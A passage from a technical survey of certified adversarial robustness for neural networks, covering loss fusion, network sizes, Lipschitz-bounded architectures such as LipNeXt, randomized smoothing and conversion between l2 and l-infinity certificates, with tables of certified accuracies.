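SortNet, a different kind of network, does better at 8/255. It replaces linear layers and ReLUs with operations whose outputs change by no more than the largest change to any input, so the margin directly gives a certificate. Its certified accuracy of 40.39% and ordinary accuracy of 54.84% are both higher than AD-CERT's. De Palma takes the strength of such networks at this radius as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about eight points below AD-CERT's.

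## How large and deep certified networks have become

Most recent papers on certified training, including the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, use a seven-layer network called CNN7. Its size has not changed since Gowal and colleagues trained their large network in 2018. Researchers have also trained much deeper networks against relaxations. The table lists examples from 2018 to 2026, counting only layers with weights. A dash marks a missing figure.

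| Year | Trained by | Layers | Hidden units | Parameters | Dataset and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wong and Kolter | 4 | 4,804 | 166,000 | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.20% | 94.18% |
| 2018 | Wong and colleagues | 4 residual blocks | 107,000 | 4.2 million | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% |
| 2018 | Gowal and colleagues | 7 | 230,000 | 17 million | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 32.04% |
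| 2018 | Gowal and colleagues | 10 | 1.8 million | 8 million | Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| 2020 | DiffAI, ResNet18 | 18 | 558,000 | – | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.2% | 26.8% |
| 2020 | DiffAI, ResNet34 | 34 | 967,000 | – | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| 2020 | Xu and colleagues | 3 residual blocks | – | – | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.82% | 15.86% |
| 2021 | Shi and colleagues | 7 | 230,000 | 17 million | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% |
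| 2024 | Balauca and colleagues | 5 | – | 1.25 million | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| 2025 | Mao and colleagues | 7 | – | 17 million | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 7 | 230,000 | 17 million | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |

The DiffAI figures come from the 1,000 test images on which Müller and colleagues timed their verifier. The ResNet34 has 34 layers and almost a million neurons, so relaxation-based training can run on deep networks. But it had fewer certified images than the 18-layer version, and both had fewer than the seven-layer network from 2018 at the same radius.

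The parameter count overstates CNN7's size. On CIFAR-10, its last convolutional layer has 32,768 outputs, and the matrix connecting them to 512 hidden units holds 16.8 million of the network's 17.2 million weights. The five convolutional layers have about 407,000 weights in total.

Computing time probably helps explain why the field has kept this design. Mao and colleagues note that the best verifiers, which produce the final certificates, need computation that grows exponentially with network size. Tuning adds more computation, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the grid searches for the CTBENCH benchmark needed up to 250 evaluations. A larger standard network would slow each of these runs and make results harder to compare with earlier ones.

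### Loss fusion

To bound the margins linearly, backward substitution propagates one row of coefficients to the input for each incorrect class, or 199 rows on TinyImageNet and 999 on Downscaled ImageNet. The loss fusion method of Xu and colleagues needs only one row because it bounds the loss itself.

The cross-entropy loss equals log S, where

S = 1 + sum over rivals of e^(−margin).

The logarithm is increasing, so an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss. Loss fusion first uses intervals to find lower and upper bounds on each margin. Between these bounds, the curve e^(−margin) lies below the straight line that joins its ends. Replacing each exponential with its line therefore gives an upper bound on S that is a weighted sum of the margins plus a constant.

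Each margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, so their weighted sum is also linear. The sum has one coefficient per neuron in that layer, however many classes there are, and backward substitution carries this single row of coefficients to the input. With intervals for the hidden neurons, the time to bound the loss no longer depends on the number of classes.

Suppose two rivals have margins 2 + x and 2 − x, where x ranges from −1 to 1. Each margin then lies between 1 and 3. Bounding the margins separately sets both to 1, which no single x can do, and gives S = 1 + 2e⁻¹ ≈ 1.74 and a loss of 0.55. With loss fusion, the lines bounding the two exponentials have the same slope, so x cancels from their sum. The bound on S is then 1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³ ≈ 1.42, which gives a loss of 0.35. This is the true worst-case loss, and computing it took one backward pass instead of two.

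Xu and colleagues prove that loss fusion never gives a looser bound than bounding each margin separately, provided both methods start from the same lower and upper bounds on the margins. In practice the starting bounds usually differ, because loss fusion takes them from interval bounds while the older, separate-margin method computes the lower bounds by backward substitution. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that loss fusion gives a tighter training loss.

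The reduction in training time is more certain. Xu and colleagues trained the seven-layer network on TinyImageNet with the largest batches that fit on four GPUs. Loss fusion raised the batch size from 12 images to 600 and cut the time per epoch from 4,344 seconds to 98. Without loss fusion, their WideResNet and DenseNet did not fit in memory on this dataset even with one image per GPU.

### What the larger architectures gained

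Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that interval and relaxation methods need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. This is too strong for interval bounds, with or without loss fusion, because they need only a few times the compute of ordinary training. The claim is much more accurate for linear bounds on every layer.

Loss fusion let Xu and colleagues test whether more elaborate architectures improve certified accuracy. Their auto_LiRPA library computes bounds from a network's computational graph, so the bounds don't have to be derived again for each new architecture. The WideResNet and ResNeXt they tested were smaller than the usual versions. The WideResNet had three residual blocks with six convolutional layers in total, so it was about as deep as CNN7. The ResNeXt had three blocks on CIFAR-10 and six on TinyImageNet.

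The table gives certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Intervals provided the certificates for every network.

| Network | CIFAR-10, IBP | CIFAR-10, loss fusion | TinyImageNet, IBP | TinyImageNet, loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 30.44% | 33.38% | 12.04% | 12.69% |
| DenseNet | 30.41% | 32.43% | 13.13% | 14.56% |
| WideResNet | 29.96% | 32.23% | 14.85% | 15.86% |
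| ResNeXt | 29.59% | 31.75% | 12.30% | 13.05% |

Training with loss fusion improved certified accuracy in all eight comparisons, by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about one on TinyImageNet. As with CROWN-IBP, only the earlier part of training used the linear bounds. On CIFAR-10, the last 1,100 of the 2,000 epochs used interval bounds alone.

Changing the architecture helped less. On CIFAR-10, none of the three architectures did better than the plain seven-layer network. On TinyImageNet, the WideResNet beat that network by about three points with either method, and Xu and colleagues had used a WideResNet 2.5 times as wide as their CIFAR-10 version. This agrees with the later finding by Mao, Müller and colleagues that wider networks improved certified accuracy while deeper ones did not.

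With better training, the seven-layer network later overtook the WideResNet. Mao and colleagues reached 27.73% on TinyImageNet with MTL-IBP, more than double the 12.04% of the table's plain interval-trained network, which has the same number of layers.

Loss fusion also made linear bounds usable on the 1,000 classes of Downscaled ImageNet. A WideResNet reached a certified accuracy of 8.73%, compared with the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues had obtained with interval bounds. The WideResNet's accuracy on unperturbed images was only 16.23%. It withstood PGD attacks on 10.26% of the images, so a perfect verifier could have raised its certified accuracy by at most about 1.5 points.

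Xu and colleagues applied the same library to a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, but theirs had one layer and a hidden size of 64. It classified the sentiment of film reviews in which up to six words could be swapped for synonyms. Certified training raised certified accuracy from 38.7% to 77.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.0% to 78.5%. Support for an architecture therefore doesn't show that certified training works well on large versions of it.

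### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another way to certify a network is to limit how fast its outputs can change. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most K times that distance. If a margin is K-Lipschitz and equals m at the original input, it stays positive for every input closer than m/K to the original, so m/K is a certified radius. The same K for a given pair of classes works for every image, and the method doesn't require pre-activation bounds for any neuron.

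The usual upper bound on K is the product of the layers' constants. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. In the l2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance, a weight matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In the two-ReLU network with margin 1 − y₁ − y₂, both weight matrices have constant √2, so K is at most 2. The margin at the origin is 1, which gives an l2 radius of 1/2. This is the exact radius, because the margin reaches zero at (1/2, 0).

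The product is exact in this example because the first layer lengthens every vector by the same factor. In most networks, consecutive layers stretch different directions most, so the product becomes looser with depth. Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve the length of every vector.

A residual block that outputs x + g(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus the constant of g. This bound is exact only if the input change that g amplifies most produces an output change in the same direction, which Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling in Depth*, considered unlikely in high dimensions. Their LiResNet therefore uses a single convolution for g and applies the activation function after the addition. This makes the block linear before the activation, so they can estimate its constant directly.

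LiResNet also used a new loss. Earlier Lipschitz training penalised only the strongest rival class, which kept changing when there were many classes. In the first 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, the strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images. The new loss raises every rival's score by the most that it could gain on the true class within the perturbation radius. On ImageNet, LiResNet reached a certified accuracy of 14.2% at an l2 radius of 1. To its developers' knowledge, this was the first time that deterministic certification had scaled to ImageNet, although Gowal and colleagues had certified a network on the 64-by-64 version in 2018.

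*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as CNN7 has. Its training method multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation at every step, so the matrix stays orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, but the steps are small enough that a few terms of its series suffice. A correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

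LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It replaces the ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

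The table compares LipNeXt with the earlier architecture on ImageNet. Both used separate training runs for the two l2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255: ordinary | Certified | Radius 1: ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

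Size alone does not explain these gains. On TinyImageNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at radius 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million certified 32.0%.

Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, going from 8 layers to 32 raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, and 64 layers gave 26.9%. Their tables list both 26.8% and 28.9% for 128 layers at this width, so it is unclear whether depth had stopped helping. With the parameter count fixed at a billion, 32 layers did best.

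These networks improve with size, but the proof requires every layer to have a small, tightly known Lipschitz constant, which rules out ordinary attention layers. The networks can also overfit on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues countered overfitting with synthetic training images.

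### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a modified classifier instead of the network itself. The modified classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise in each coordinate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how much the frequency of each class can change. Cullen and colleagues give the resulting l2 radius, in a form that goes back to work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, as

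r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most frequent class, p₂ is an upper confidence bound on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

The proof does not depend on the network's internals, so it works for almost any architecture and does not become looser with depth. Researchers have studied smoothing extensively on full-size ImageNet images, and in 2023 Hu, Zou and colleagues wrote that methods based on it had by far the best certified performance. They still chose deterministic certificates, because smoothing can certify an unsafe input by chance, at a rate of about 0.1%.

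Smoothing also moves the computation from training to certification. Hu and colleagues report that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes, so most evaluations cover at most 1,000 images. More passes increase the radius only slowly. Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is 2.46σ with 1,000 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

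### Converting between norms

The results for LipNeXt and smoothing use the l2 norm, while those for relaxation-based training use the l-infinity norm. An l2 ball of radius r limits the total change, so an attacker can change one pixel by r or all pixels by much less. Changing all d coordinates by ε gives an l2 distance of ε√d, so an l2 certificate of radius r guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d. An l-infinity certificate of radius ε guarantees an l2 radius of only ε, because a larger l2 perturbation could change a single coordinate by more than ε.

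A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and √3,072 is about 55.4.

| Certificate | Guaranteed l2 radius | Guaranteed l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| l2, 36/255 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| l2, 108/255 | 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
| l2, 1 | 255/255 | 4.6/255 |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

On a 32-by-32 colour image, an l2 radius of 36/255 does not guarantee that every colour value can change by even one step (1/255), although the number is much larger than an l-infinity radius of 2/255. The l-infinity radius that an l2 radius guarantees is smaller by a factor equal to the square root of the number of colour values, so the gap grows with the image. For a 224-by-224 colour image the factor is 388, and an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.66/255.

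On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 108/255 comes close to guaranteeing the usual l-infinity radius of 2/255. The best LipNeXt at that l2 radius has 512 million parameters, was trained with synthetic images and certified 55.8% of test images. AD-CERT certified 65.08% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 with a thirtieth of the parameters. This comparison is biased toward AD-CERT, because AD-CERT was trained for the l-infinity ball and LipNeXt may be more robust in that norm than its l2 certificate can prove. In l2 distance, AD-CERT's certificate guarantees a radius of only 2/255, far below the 36/255 at which LipNeXt certified 81.7% of the images.
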